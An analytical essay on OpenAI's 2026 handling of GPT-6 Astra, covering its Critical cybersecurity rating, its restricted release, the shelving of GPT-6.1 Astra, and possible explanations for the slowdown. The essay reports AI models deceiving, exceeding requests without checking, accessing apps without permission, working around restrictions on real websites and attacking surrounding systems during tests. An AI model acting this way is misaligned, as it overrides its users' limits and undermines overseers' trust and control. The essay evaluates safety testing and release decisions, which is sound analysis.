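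On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. During one test, the model had found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI nonetheless judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

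A score of zero is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of runs. A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of runs has about a 13 percent chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. The test also imitated an incident that OpenAI already knew about, so it was better suited to catching a repeat of that incident than a new kind of failure.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so that they could fix weaknesses. OpenAI later recorded in the model's system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests by 22 September, so it had released the model on evidence that was not yet final.

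In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's decision might be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of cybersecurity. Anthropic had made a related decision in April, when it revealed the capabilities of its Claude Mythos model but did not release it to the public. A developer can restrict who uses a dangerous model, delay it for everyone, or do one after the other, as OpenAI did.

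### The model OpenAI cancelled

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Twenty-five days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

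Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also accessed apps without permission, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

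OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for deception, so deception did not automatically trigger the cancellation. But OpenAI had argued in *Path to Astra* that a model at the Critical level could cause serious harm if it ignored its limits, even without a malicious user. It had also started to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. By those standards, deception by an equally capable successor would be a serious failure.

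In 2025, OpenAI released the flattering update, which some expert testers had found slightly off. In 2026, it gave up a planned launch because a model behaved badly in tests. OpenAI may have learned from the earlier mistake, but the 2026 problem was also larger and easier to measure.

The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it first appears, since the company could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. It also released two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, and then GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI had planned to release a new Astra in October, so customers got one between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on the intended date. Giving up the first Astra would have been a much harder decision, because OpenAI would have had nothing comparable to sell.

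Keverenge also reports that OpenAI thought some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 had missed last-minute improvements. Late changes complicate safety testing too, because a result applies only to the version tested. On launch day, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was not a product withdrawal, but it made the evaluations less realistic because they could no longer show how a model would act on real websites.

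### Five explanations for the change

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 quickly in December 2025, when its executives were talking about a rival. The following August, they talked about the dangers of their own model, Astra, and slowed down. This difference is consistent with the theory that framing affects risk-taking and with at least four other explanations.

| | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Astra, August 2026 |
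|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' main concern** | Google's progress | The model's ability to attack computer systems |
| **Competition** | Google had just taken the lead on many benchmarks. | OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative. |
| **Investors** | A public share sale was a distant prospect. | OpenAI was preparing for one. |
| **Cybersecurity threshold** | Below High | Possibly Critical |
| **Recent incident** | None on a similar scale | Its agents had just attacked other organizations. |
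| **Release** | 10 days after the alarm | 27 days after the alarm, with restrictions |

A fixed threshold is the best-supported explanation for the measures that applied only to Astra. OpenAI had written the rule in advance and announced its conclusion within a day, and the extra restrictions covered the one model that might have crossed the threshold. If GPT-5.2 had reached the same level in December, the rule would have required OpenAI to slow down then, though it is unknown whether executives in the middle of a code red would have applied it as strictly.

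The incident is the best explanation for the training pause in July. Anthropic's decision in October to suspend internet access supports the idea that incidents can have this effect. The company made that decision after discovering misbehaviour, and its explanation did not rely on a new capability threshold. But an incident can also change how people apply an existing rule, because testers who have just watched agents attack another company will find it harder to dismiss a borderline result.

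Competition continued in August. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, within hours of OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical. Two days later OpenAI released Astra and said that it surpassed Anthropic's best models. The theory that rivals always make developers hurry can't explain why OpenAI slowed down, but competition might explain why the delay lasted four weeks and not four months. Competition may also have made the September cancellation easier, because in the race model a company that is ahead can take more precautions.

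The planned share sale could have encouraged OpenAI to launch Astra, because investors want growth, or to delay it, because another break-in shortly before the sale would have frightened them. The Financial Times report that Constantin relayed links the sale to the reorganization of the Preparedness team, not to Astra's release date. Politicians were also paying attention. Congressman Ted Lieu's office posted an article, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), that mentions a proposed "AI Kill Switch" bill. If OpenAI expected new rules, it had a reason to show that it could restrain itself.

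Framing is the hardest explanation to test, because the executives' words followed the events. OpenAI described Astra as a danger after its evaluations had found one. Brockman's enthusiasm in September did not prevent a cautious decision later that month, which counts against a simple theory that talk of opportunity makes a company reckless. But he was speaking to reporters, and OpenAI's executives may have said something quite different to the people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra.

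OpenAI said it was revising its safety rules because of both the Hugging Face breach and Astra nearing the threshold. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, places the revision after the breach, while the summary published with the article connects it to Astra.

Five possible causes of the slowdown differed between December and August. Any one of them, or any combination, could have produced it, which gives 31 possible explanations. A comparison of the two dates is equally consistent with all of them. Examining more decisions by the same company helps only if the causes vary separately, and in 2026 they mostly appeared together.

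Not every earlier delay fits the pattern of the summer. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his reason, that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI had not recently suffered a major security incident or announced a Critical result. It apparently waited because the release would be irreversible, and it published the model less than a month later. Whether a release can be reversed is therefore a sixth possible influence. It also matters for Astra, since OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

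Comparing companies would be more informative. If two developers faced equal pressure from a rival's launch and only one had recently had an incident, a difference in their next decisions would be some evidence of the incident's effect. Few clean comparisons of this kind exist for the summer of 2026, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed security incidents of their own at about the same time as OpenAI.
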